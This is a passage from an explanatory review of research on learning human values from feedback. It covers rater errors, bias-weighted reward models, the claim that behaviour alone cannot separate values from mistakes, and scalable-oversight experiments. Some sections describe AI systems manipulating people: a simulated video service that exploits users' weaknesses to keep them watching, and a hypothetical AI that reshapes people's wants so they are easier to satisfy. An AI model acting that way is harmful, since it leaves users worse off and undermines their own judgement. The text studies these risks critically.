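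Raters can also be wrong about what the AI has just done. In a well-known early case, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If the learner knows that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is still good evidence that grasping is desirable, despite the rater's mistake.

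To make this precise, they describe each piece of AI behaviour by its features, such as whether code works, is simple, or contains a security flaw. A rating is the sum of the values of the features the rater believes are present. Suppose a rater gives working code 2 points and would take off 10 for a security flaw. If she overlooks a flaw in working code, she gives the code 2 points. If she never notices a flaw in anything she rates, her ratings will be the same whether she dislikes flaws or likes them.

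If she also notices a flaw in one piece of working code and rates it −8, the difference between −8 and 2 shows that a flaw lowers her rating by 10 points. The learner can then value the code she misjudged at −8 as well, although she gave it 2. Lang and Forré prove more generally that a rater's ratings determine the value of everything, including the things she got wrong, if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has at some point believed she was seeing.

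However, the learner must know what she believed, which here means which flaws she noticed. Lang and Forré relax this requirement somewhat. An inexact model of her beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model could and her ratings still leave only one answer. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but they support their approach with theorems, not experiments.

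### Turning down suspect labels

Horter and colleagues have applied the most direct version of this view to language models. They keep the standard reward-model formula but give each label its own β, which is lower when the label seems to result from a known bias.

A language model acts as judge. It looks at the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The label's β is then

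β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which β reaches one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the method close to a switch. A label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

The main dataset has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues left out one of these, stereotyping, because they count it as a social bias. They turned each remaining case into a choice between the least biased answer, which they counted as correct, and the most biased one. They then simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a language model.

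The language model chose the correct answer 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before this training. When it was trained on the same labels with a fixed β, its accuracy fell to about 1.8 per cent, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Giving each label a random β was no better.

It is easy to work out why no fixed β could have helped. Let g be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased one. Training tries to reduce the loss, which for each label is

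−log logistic(β × (reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer))

At g = 0, where the reward model favours neither answer, a correct label with rationality parameter β_c contributes a slope of −β_c/2, so it pushes g up. A biased label with parameter β_b contributes +β_b/2 and pushes g down. With three biased labels for each correct one, the total slope is

(3β_b − β_c)/2

Training reduces the loss, so g rises only if the β of each biased label (β_b) is less than a third of the β of each correct one (β_c). Because the loss is bowl-shaped, the sign of its slope at zero also determines which answer has the higher reward at the end of training.

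If every label has the same β, the slope equals β, which is positive, so the fit favours the biased answer. With β = 1, the best fit is g = −ln 3, or about −1.1. Lowering β to 0.1 widens this gap but doesn't reverse it. If the correct labels have a β of 0.95 and the biased ones 0.05, the best fit is g ≈ 2.5, which favours the correct answer.

The same calculation for other mixtures fits the results of Horter and colleagues well:

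| Biased labels per correct label | β of a biased label must be below | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the β of a correct label | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | one third of it | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | one fifth of it | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal numbers and a fixed β, the two kinds of label cancel out and the trained model is close to guessing.

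The calculation also explains why the judge has to assess the rater's choice and not just the question. Many people get the Linda problem wrong, but a correct answer to it is an especially useful label. A method that gives less weight to every label on tricky questions lowers β_c and β_b together, leaving their ratio unchanged. Horter and colleagues tested this on a smaller dataset of 205 questions. Correcting by the question alone gave 9.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as no correction, while correcting by the choice alone gave 54.6 per cent.

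The adjustment didn't significantly reduce the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It also worked on a second language model, which went from 45.8 per cent before training to 60.0 per cent afterwards.

These effects are large, but the experiment favoured the method in several ways. The biased labels were simulated. Real raters don't choose between one answer that is plainly right and another written to contain a single textbook error, and their errors depend on their mood, knowledge and loyalties. The researchers also knew the right answers. They used labelled examples to choose k and θ and to correct the judge, with 20 examples for each bias to find where it was systematically wrong. A developer deciding which of two condolence messages is better has no such examples.

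The method also depends on the judge recognising the bias. For the 21 biases where it identified the more biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point, though the judge's failures did no further harm. A designer can correct only errors that a person or model can already identify, so a bias that the judge shares with the raters would probably go uncorrected.

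### Could the system exploit what it learns?

One objection to this view is Armstrong's warning that a system could exploit the errors it learns about. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) conclude in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, because an AI that knows only their values has to offer them something they want in order to get its way.

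They illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and aims to have the user watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

e^(−(R² + W²))

where R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences and W is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only the preferences affect how much the user benefits, which is 10 − 100R² compared with doing something else.

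For example, a good film with R² = 0.05 and few effective tricks (W² = 0.6) has a 52 per cent chance of being watched and is worth 5 to the user. The service instead picks a mediocre film with R² = 0.15 and well-chosen tricks (W² = 0.1), which has a 78 per cent chance of being watched but is worth −5.

In the simulation, a service with complete information about its users got them to finish 77 per cent of the videos but left them worse off, with an average benefit of −2.4. A service that always chose the video users would most prefer got them to finish only 46 per cent, with an average benefit of about +3. A service that started with information only about users' weaknesses exploited those weaknesses from the first day, while one that started with information only about their preferences did the least harm.

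But in the same simulation, the services that started without information about users' weaknesses learned them from what people watched. Their behaviour converged on that of the service that had full information from the start, including the harm to users. Keeping a model of human error out of a system therefore only delays exploitation if the system can gain from it and has enough data to learn from. In the long run, the outcome depended on the service's goal. The service that left people better off was designed to give them what they preferred, while the others were designed to keep them watching.

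It may not be possible to withhold knowledge of cognitive biases from language models anyway. Horter and colleagues could use ready-made models to judge bias because the models had already learned a good deal about them from their training text.

The delay could still matter. Gorman and Armstrong are partly concerned with systems whose goals are unfinished because their designers are still working out the right assumptions and correcting them. Giving such a system a detailed model of human weakness at the start increases what it can do with a wrong goal. A designer could reduce the risk by keeping the error model in a separate program that only adjusts the labels, as Horter and colleagues do, and by never rewarding the trained system for engagement or approval alone.

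Developers can also misuse an error model. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters videos of how an AI behaves so that their beliefs about it become accurate, but note that a developer could use such videos to hide the AI's failures and steer the ratings. They recommend choosing videos that are representative of the AI's current behaviour.

### Interpreting the campaigner's click

The toll campaigner preferred answer A, which claims that the toll cut traffic. On this view, the developer should ask what she believed when she chose it and what kind of error, if any, would lead someone with her values to make that choice, instead of simply counting her preference.

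Lang and Forré's approach works well if she compared a summer month with a winter month. She thought that A was accurate, so her click is evidence that she values accuracy. A learner that models this belief and has access to the traffic records should give the higher reward to B, even though she chose A, because B has the accuracy she was looking for.

The method of Horter and colleagues would treat her label more crudely. Suppose the judge estimates a 50% chance that bias influenced her choice. With the settings from the main experiment, her label gets a β of about 0.05, so it has roughly a twentieth of the influence of a label that looks sound. This limits the harm if she was protecting a belief, but if she chose A because it was clearer and kinder, the developer has given a real preference far too little weight.

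The judge also has very little evidence, because it sees only the question, the two answers and the click. Attributing the click to a concern for accuracy is correct if she sincerely believes that the toll worked, but not if she is just supporting her side.

More data about the campaigner would help the developer predict fairly well when she will choose the answer that favours her side. If she reliably picks the accurate answer about tolls in other towns, she cares about accuracy and can read traffic records, so something about her own campaign changes her choices. Whether to correct those choices is harder to settle, because someone who values supporting her side could make exactly the same choices in every comparison as someone who values accuracy but whose loyalty distorts her judgement.

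## The view that behaviour alone cannot tell an error from a value

On this view, the toll campaigner's choices fit more than one account of her values, as anyone's would. Any behaviour is consistent with many sets of values, each combined with its own account of the person's errors, and watching for longer doesn't reduce their number. People may still have real preferences. The claim is only that a learner cannot infer them from behaviour without first assuming something about the errors.

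The main argument comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward, R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns R into a policy, π. The policy specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward fit the person if

p(R) = π

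The learner can observe only π and has to infer both p and R from it. This is like trying to work out two numbers knowing only that their product is 12.

### Someone who always takes the drink

Suppose a bartender offers a man a drink every evening, and he always takes it. At least three explanations fit:

| How he chooses | What the drink is worth to him | What would serve him best |
|---|---|---|
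| He picks what he likes most | 1 | Offering the drink |
| He picks what he likes least | −1 | Withholding the drink |
| He acts from habit, whatever he likes | 0 | It makes no difference |

All three predict with certainty that he takes the drink, so a learner that starts by giving each a probability of one third will still give each one third after a thousand evenings.

The standard choice formula allows for the possibility that he picks what he likes least, absurd as that sounds. If β = 1 and the drink is worth 3 points more to him than going without, he takes it with probability logistic(1 × 3), or 95 per cent. If β = −1 and the drink is worth 3 points less, the probability is logistic(−1 × −3), which is also 95 per cent. Developers avoid the second reading by assuming that β is positive, which they have to do before they see any data.

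Observing him on other evenings doesn't help. Suppose he refuses the drink when he has to drive. If he picks what he likes most, he values getting home safely more than the drink. If he picks what he likes least, he dislikes the drink but dislikes getting home safely even more. If he acts from habit, his habit is to drink only when he doesn't have to drive. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is also behaviour that we have to explain with p and R.

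### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a theorem: for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but more observation would not avoid the result, because they assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best, and an observer can remove some ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments. Neither point helps when the person's rationality is unknown. They see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that descriptions of what is cannot establish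 what ought to be.

The possible damage is large. An AI's regret is the reward it misses by acting as it does instead of in the best possible way. Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that, whatever an AI does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The reason is easy to see if we compare any reward R with its opposite, −R:

regret under R + regret under −R = best − worst

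Here "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest totals that any behaviour could earn, measured by R. The AI's own total is added in one regret and subtracted in the other, so it cancels out when the two are summed. The two regrets therefore add up to the gap between best and worst, and at least one of them must be at least half that gap.

Suppose either that serving the man is worth 1 and refusing him is worth −1, or the reverse, and a robot bartender has no information about which is true. If it always serves him, its regret is either 0 or 2. If it tosses a coin to decide, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret.

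This is a worst-case result, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a man is to hate the drink he always takes. To estimate that, a learner needs to know how plausible each planner is before it sees any behaviour. In the example of Alice and the doughnut shop, the designer supplied these probabilities. Shah and colleagues found that without any such starting assumption, a learner can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong goals.

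Giving even a small probability to a wrong explanation can change what an AI does. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can either leave people alone or manipulate them into wanting something that is easy to supply. Suppose someone left alone would score 60 by their own values. After manipulation, they would score 100 by their new wants and 58 by their old values. If the AI gives a 10 per cent chance to the explanation that the new wants are the person's true values in that situation, manipulation has an expected score of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 58 = 62.2. This is more than the 60 from leaving them alone, so the AI manipulates them.

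### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't eliminate the absurd explanations of the drinker's behaviour.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A learner with a simplicity prior gives shorter explanations a higher starting probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit of program length.

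If a planner and a reward fit the man, applying the planner to the reward produces his policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions can also turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. For the creature of habit, the planner always outputs the policy and the reward is zero. For the perfectly rational man, the reward is 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. For the man who picks what he likes least, the reward is −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

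Suppose the shortest program for everything the man would do is a million bits long, and each extra instruction takes at most 50 bits. Then every pair that fits his behaviour is at least 999,950 bits long, and each of the three explanations is at most about 1,000,150 bits long. A sensible account might be that he enjoys drinking, values his health, and has less self-control late in the evening. This account could be at most 200 bits shorter than the absurd ones, and it could be far longer.

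Reversing the signs also works on the sensible account. For any planner and reward, a learner can reverse both the planner's aim and the reward without changing the behaviour. The two accounts are about equally simple, so simplicity barely distinguishes what someone values from its opposite.

Other measures of simplicity don't change much. The result still holds if the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the explanation that the man wants nothing, and penalising only complicated planners favours the explanation that he is always right. A designer could rule out all three explanations by requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. But the learner could then treat the man as acting from habit in half of all situations and as perfectly rational in the other half.

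The theorem that any reward fits any behaviour and the claim that the three explanations fit are both proved without conditions. The claims about simplicity hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the extra instructions briefly. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is written "0" and every other account is enormously long. The condition seems mild, though, since ordinary languages can reverse a sign or pick the largest of several numbers in a line or two.

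Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is much more complicated than the absurd ones, and they argue for this from the detail it would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to include the size of this effect for each product and each person. It also involves decisions that behaviour doesn't settle. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's errors therefore contains information about whoever wrote it that nobody could extract from the behaviour alone.

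NeurIPS (2018) published its reviewers' comments on an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which the machine-learning conference accepted. One reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the real contribution, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result about regret. The same reviewer thought the draft gave too little support for the assumption that the sensible account is complex, but found the reply to this criticism convincing. Another complained that the work involved no human behaviour and that existing methods perform well enough in practice despite the ambiguity.

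A critic in forum discussions made a more basic objection. The man's values and his way of planning produce his behaviour, so the shortest program for his behaviour may well contain them. The "habit" explanation would then contain the sensible account plus some extra instructions, so the sensible account would be simpler. An advantage of only 20 bits would make it about a million times as probable. The reply was that a sensible account must also specify where the man's behaviour falls short of his values, and nobody has found a simple way to derive this from behaviour. It is still unknown whether the most compact description of what people do has a separate part that corresponds to what they value, and the disagreement depends on the answer.

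The critic also thought that the argument proved too much, since one can take any theory and add two changes that cancel out. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. In physics it doesn't matter which theory is right, because both make the same predictions, but it matters a great deal with preferences, because an AI would act on the part that behaviour cannot reveal. A commenter on the post suggests that someone who drinks coffee every day may not want it, and may only be unable to wake up without it. In the commenter's other example, a learner could conclude that people who avoid heroin want it and are making a mistake, since people who try it then behave as if they want it.

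*preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes value learning from prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating people as having beliefs and desires because this helps to predict them. A value learner does so to satisfy the desires, so good predictions aren't enough. All of this explains why the ambiguity would be harmful, but it doesn't answer the critic's point that twists that cancel out make an explanation longer, as angels do, and that a simplicity prior penalises even a few extra bits. Reversed values are therefore a weaker threat than the other two explanations, which would be much simpler than the sensible account if the conjecture is right.

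### The same problem in economics

Economists had already met a version of this problem when inferring preferences from choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey their results in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People's choices depend on their preferences, their beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how much they discount the future. Without further restrictions, choices don't determine all three. With ten possible situations and two actions in each, behaviour gives only ten probabilities, while the preferences, beliefs and discounting together involve roughly 200 unknowns.

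Suppose people carry an umbrella whenever the nuisance of carrying it is smaller than the chance of rain times the harm of getting wet. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 20 per cent and puts the harm at 10 will accept a nuisance of up to 2. Someone who thinks the chance is 80 per cent and puts the harm at 2.5 will accept the same nuisance. They will make the same choice about every umbrella, however heavy it is.

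Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real frequencies. If it rains on 20 per cent of days, the economist infers that the harm of getting wet is 10. But if the person believes the chance is 80 per cent, the economist has overestimated the harm fourfold. Rational expectations may be a fair assumption about commuters who have driven the same roads for years, but it is a poor one for studying motivated belief because it assumes that people don't make the very errors being studied.

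Another common restriction is to assume that the value of one action in each situation is known, such as zero for giving up on a serial. If the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the preferences wrong. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case where the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Such a reward fits any behaviour, much like a reward of 1 for whatever the drinker does, but its predictions can fail when circumstances change.

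Researchers can infer people's beliefs from their behaviour when they already know what those people want. Professional tennis players want to win, so economists could set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also making some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the economists could infer from the direction of each serve how the players thought it would affect their chances. Chatbot feedback has no comparable win or loss that researchers could use to set the reward.

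Developers read the standard formula for preference training as describing people who sometimes choose by mistake. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them at that moment, and that their choices look random only because an observer cannot see their passing preferences. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model gives the same probabilities as a standard machine-learning model in which the choice itself is random, provided that the two use the same scale. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether someone made a mistake or acted on a passing preference.

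Inference from behaviour can still be useful. Rawat and Rust point out that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. They also describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers generally know where they are going and want to get there, so assuming they are roughly competent does little harm.

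### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. A new user of a film service may try comedies and documentaries before finding that they prefer thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a user from their choices alone.

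If an observer knows only that a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best for that person, but in general nothing about the others. The proof uses a person who takes the same option every time. He might like that option and care for nothing else, or he might like every option equally. He loses nothing by his choices in either case, so they fit both possibilities. If the options were drinks, an AI that watched him could not tell which one to offer when his usual drink ran out.

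An observer can learn more from someone who sometimes picks the worse options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person who is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and whose estimates of the options converge to their true values. If this person eventually chooses tea 70 per cent of the time, coffee 20 per cent and water 10 per cent, and β = 1, the rewards are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. (Choices reveal only the differences between rewards, so these are shifted to add up to zero.) Early mistakes distort the result less as the number of choices grows. If the total error in the person's estimates grows with the square root of the number of choices, the average error per choice might be 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

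This is encouraging for errors that come from inexperience, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people eventually learn what is good for them. Someone who keeps misreading their own experience might never learn it.

### Making options fail on purpose

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people of this kind. Their simulated user repeatedly picks among options that succeed at unknown rates and updates an estimate of each option after every try. An observer sees which options the user picks, but not whether they succeed.

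Suppose the user's perception has a fixed distortion. A success registers as a success with probability u, and a failure registers as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds at rate μ, the user experiences a success rate of

uμ + v(1 − μ)

A user who notices every success but counts half of all failures as successes has u = 1 and v = 0.5. To this user, an option that works 40 per cent of the time seems to work 70 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). The user treats it exactly as an unbiased user treats an option that really works 70 per cent of the time, because both have the same experiences and learn from them in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the choices alone can tell the two users apart better than chance. Their statistical classifiers, tested on 10,000 simulated users of each type, were right 50 per cent of the time.

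A stronger distortion can reverse the order of the options. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that works 20 per cent of the time seems to work 70 per cent of the time, and one that works 80 per cent seems to work 40 per cent. The user would come to favour the worse option while looking like a sensible person who had found the better one.

The proof depends on the observer not knowing how well the options really work. Someone who knew that the true rate was 40 per cent could see that the user was treating the option too favourably. A developer with the traffic records can make this check for the toll, but has no comparable data for questions of taste or tact.

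Confirmation bias differs from a fixed distortion because it grows with confidence. The surer users are that an option is good, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes, so they can get stuck on a worse option. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 users got stuck on an option that worked half the time, although the best of the four options worked 80 per cent of the time. The impossibility proof covers only fixed distortions, so it is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from behaviour alone.

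An observer who can intervene can expose the bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. Suppose a user's past experience amounts to five successes and one failure, which suggests a success rate of 83 per cent. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user has five successes and 17 failures, or 23 per cent, and will probably switch. A user who has taken every forced failure for a success has 21 successes and one failure, or 95 per cent, and keeps choosing the option. In the simulations, 16 rounds reliably separated the two types of user when the observer could also force them to keep picking the option. When users chose freely and the observer only made the option fail when they picked it, it took 27 rounds.

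The same test can miss a fixed distortion. A user who overlooks half of all successes but recognises every failure (u = 0.5, v = 0) sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of such failures can distinguish the two users. A user who counts half of all failures as successes would react differently from an unbiased one, so a test might work, but Biechy and colleagues have no result on how well.

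These tests would be unpleasant for real people and wouldn't correct the biases they found. Unbiased users went through about 16 forced failures on average in the stricter version and 9.6 when they could choose freely. Biechy and colleagues accept that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate users, lose their trust or drive them away. They would also forbid fabricating outcomes, so a chatbot could not, for example, invent traffic records to see how the campaigner reacts. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, using evidence that people can check, and warn that a user who resists the evidence may be right.

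Interventions do not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, because a policy already includes how someone would react to an intervention. A user who stays with an option through 16 failures may be loyal to it, or may never have cared whether it worked. Biechy and colleagues can interpret persistence as bias because they consider only two kinds of user, both of whom want success.

### What a designer has to assume

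Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem also applies to people, people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a learner infer the rest from data.

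One possible assumption, used by Shah and colleagues, is that people are roughly competent. It rules out the possibility that a person consistently chooses what he likes least, but it is unreliable where most people make the same error.

A designer could also make assumptions about what happens inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and stays in against an opponent who is betting with great confidence. Her choice fits two opposite goals. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand. If we could see that she calculates the odds from the cards and stays in when she is likely to win, we would conclude that she wants the money. But with a real brain, we would first have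 to establish which activity represents the odds and which represents winning, and this takes further assumptions.

Signs of lying are another possible clue. If people show the same signs when they lie about their values as when they lie about facts, a developer could train a system to detect lies about facts and then apply it to what people say they value. This would be of little help in interpreting what the campaigner says if she sincerely believes that the toll worked, because she isn't lying.

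The most direct candidate is people's shared judgement of one another's irrationality. A developer could describe many choices to many people, ask which were mistakes, and look for planners that match the answers. Nearly everyone would reject the idea that the drinker hates his drink, though they might disagree about whether he enjoys it or drinks from habit. The differences between cultures and individuals that complicate a sensible account also limit this method, and so does people's partial blindness to their own biases. The campaigner's allies may say she read the evidence fairly, while her opponents say she fooled herself, so a developer would have to decide whose judgement counts before using either.

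## The view that people should be helped to judge better

A developer who can't tell from the campaigner's click whether she made an error can try to make errors less likely before she clicks. On this view, developers should ask clearer questions, train raters and help them check answers. The developer still uses the rater's own judgement, which removes much of the risk of paternalism that comes with correcting labels.

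Helping people judge better still requires normative assumptions, because a developer has to decide what counts as help. But these can be mild. For example, most people would accept that they make better decisions when they understand the question and have heard the main objection. On factual questions, researchers can also test whether the help works by giving it to only some people and comparing how many answers each group gets right.

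### Asking better questions

The easiest way to help people judge better is to ask them clearer questions. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, since developers select people, ask them questions and combine the answers. They find that it falls short of the standards of survey research. One standard is construct validity, which means that a question measures what the researcher intends. Raters asked "Which answer is better?" might judge accuracy, tone or agreement with their own views. Another standard is a clear definition of the population whose opinions the sample represents. D'Alonzo and colleagues add that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" and then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the data partly reflect the developers' instructions.

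Outsiders can seldom check how well a developer did any of this. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most gave no figures in their method sections for how often raters agreed. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data.

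Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends splitting the rater's task into separate dimensions and treating each according to the role that raters play in it. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority over something that is theirs to decide. They supply evidence when the question is whether the bridge toll cut traffic, so a developer should look for well-informed raters and check their answers against the records. But people who campaigned for the toll should arguably decide how gently an answer treats someone like them, and it would make little sense to mark their replies against an expert's.

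A developer could also ask people what they value, but the answers are only useful for some purposes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated language models' answers. The priorities matched people's overall ratings of qualities in the answers, but on average they had almost no relation to the text features the researchers used as proxies for those qualities. Requests about length did track how much weight people gave to length, so asking people directly is probably a good way to learn about that preference.

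### Training raters to use the assumed standard

Even when the question is clear, raters can apply different standards, but the formula that turns their choices into rewards assumes they all use one particular standard. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people closer to the formula instead of changing the formula. Their participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

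A rater might judge a clip by its partial return, which is the number of points the vehicle earns during the clip, or by its regret, which is how many points the vehicle's moves lose compared with the best possible moves. Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the destination. In clip A it moves three steps away and picks up a coin on each, for a net score of 0. In clip B it moves three steps closer, finds no coins, and scores −3. A is better by partial return. But the vehicle can still finish with a total of 40 points after B and only 37 after A, so B is better by regret. If a rater chooses B and the developer's formula assumes that raters judge by partial return, the developer might wrongly conclude that the rater dislikes coins.

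The researchers had taught everyone the point values, so they could check which standard people's choices fitted. In the first experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret. With about 40 people in each group, choices moved significantly towards whichever standard people saw. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires knowing the values they are trying to learn.

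Training is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate one of the standards and had them practise with feedback, which had a significant effect with only 10 people in each group. They then trained other participants on the delivery game and had them judge clips from a different one, about a spaceship. The effect of training in partial return carried over, but that of training in regret didn't. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and learning a new game tired people out. (The untrained group was already fairly close to the regret standard, which left less room for improvement.)

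Changing only the question had smaller effects. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to promote a third standard moved people significantly towards regret instead.

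Following the formula more closely didn't always improve what the learner inferred. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from untrained people's choices. The groups in the practical experiments were very small, and feedback on chatbots usually concerns single replies, where the difference between these standards mostly disappears. The experiments are good evidence that wording and training change how people express the same values in their choices. They are weaker evidence that either one improves judgment, and the campaigner wouldn't learn what happened to traffic by practising with a formula.

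### Checking an answer with an AI's help

A rater needs information to judge whether an answer is true, and judging gets harder as AI systems come to know more than their raters. Research on how people can supervise such systems is called scalable oversight. An obvious approach is to let people question the AI before they judge its answers. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people alone or the model alone.

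Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed the transcripts from a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This suggests that many of them answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

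That strategy can look like good supervision. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 per cent of a set of questions and guesses among four options on the rest, and so scores 55 per cent. A model is right 60 per cent of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76 per cent, even though the person never catches a model error on a question they couldn't answer alone. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the strategy is no better than accepting every answer. The strategy can't explain all of the 2022 results, because a second task used long stories that people had no time to read, and the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy on that task.

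In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four hard questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, but the people who chatted with it were right 69 per cent, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Another group, who also saw arguments the model had written for both possible answers, scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

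The main experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated the probability that each option was correct. Then they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look into. The group with suggestions got 73 per cent right and the group without got 74 per cent, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time.

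Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Many participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Experts also thought that only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

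Some of the extra confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and 20 minutes of searching would turn up a contradiction for three in ten wrong answers and no right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence to 81 per cent (0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7)), and this will also happen with seven in ten wrong answers. But one participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer decided the AI must be correct and considered giving it 100 per cent. If these people had been raters, their research would have made them surer of labels that rewarded the model's mistakes.

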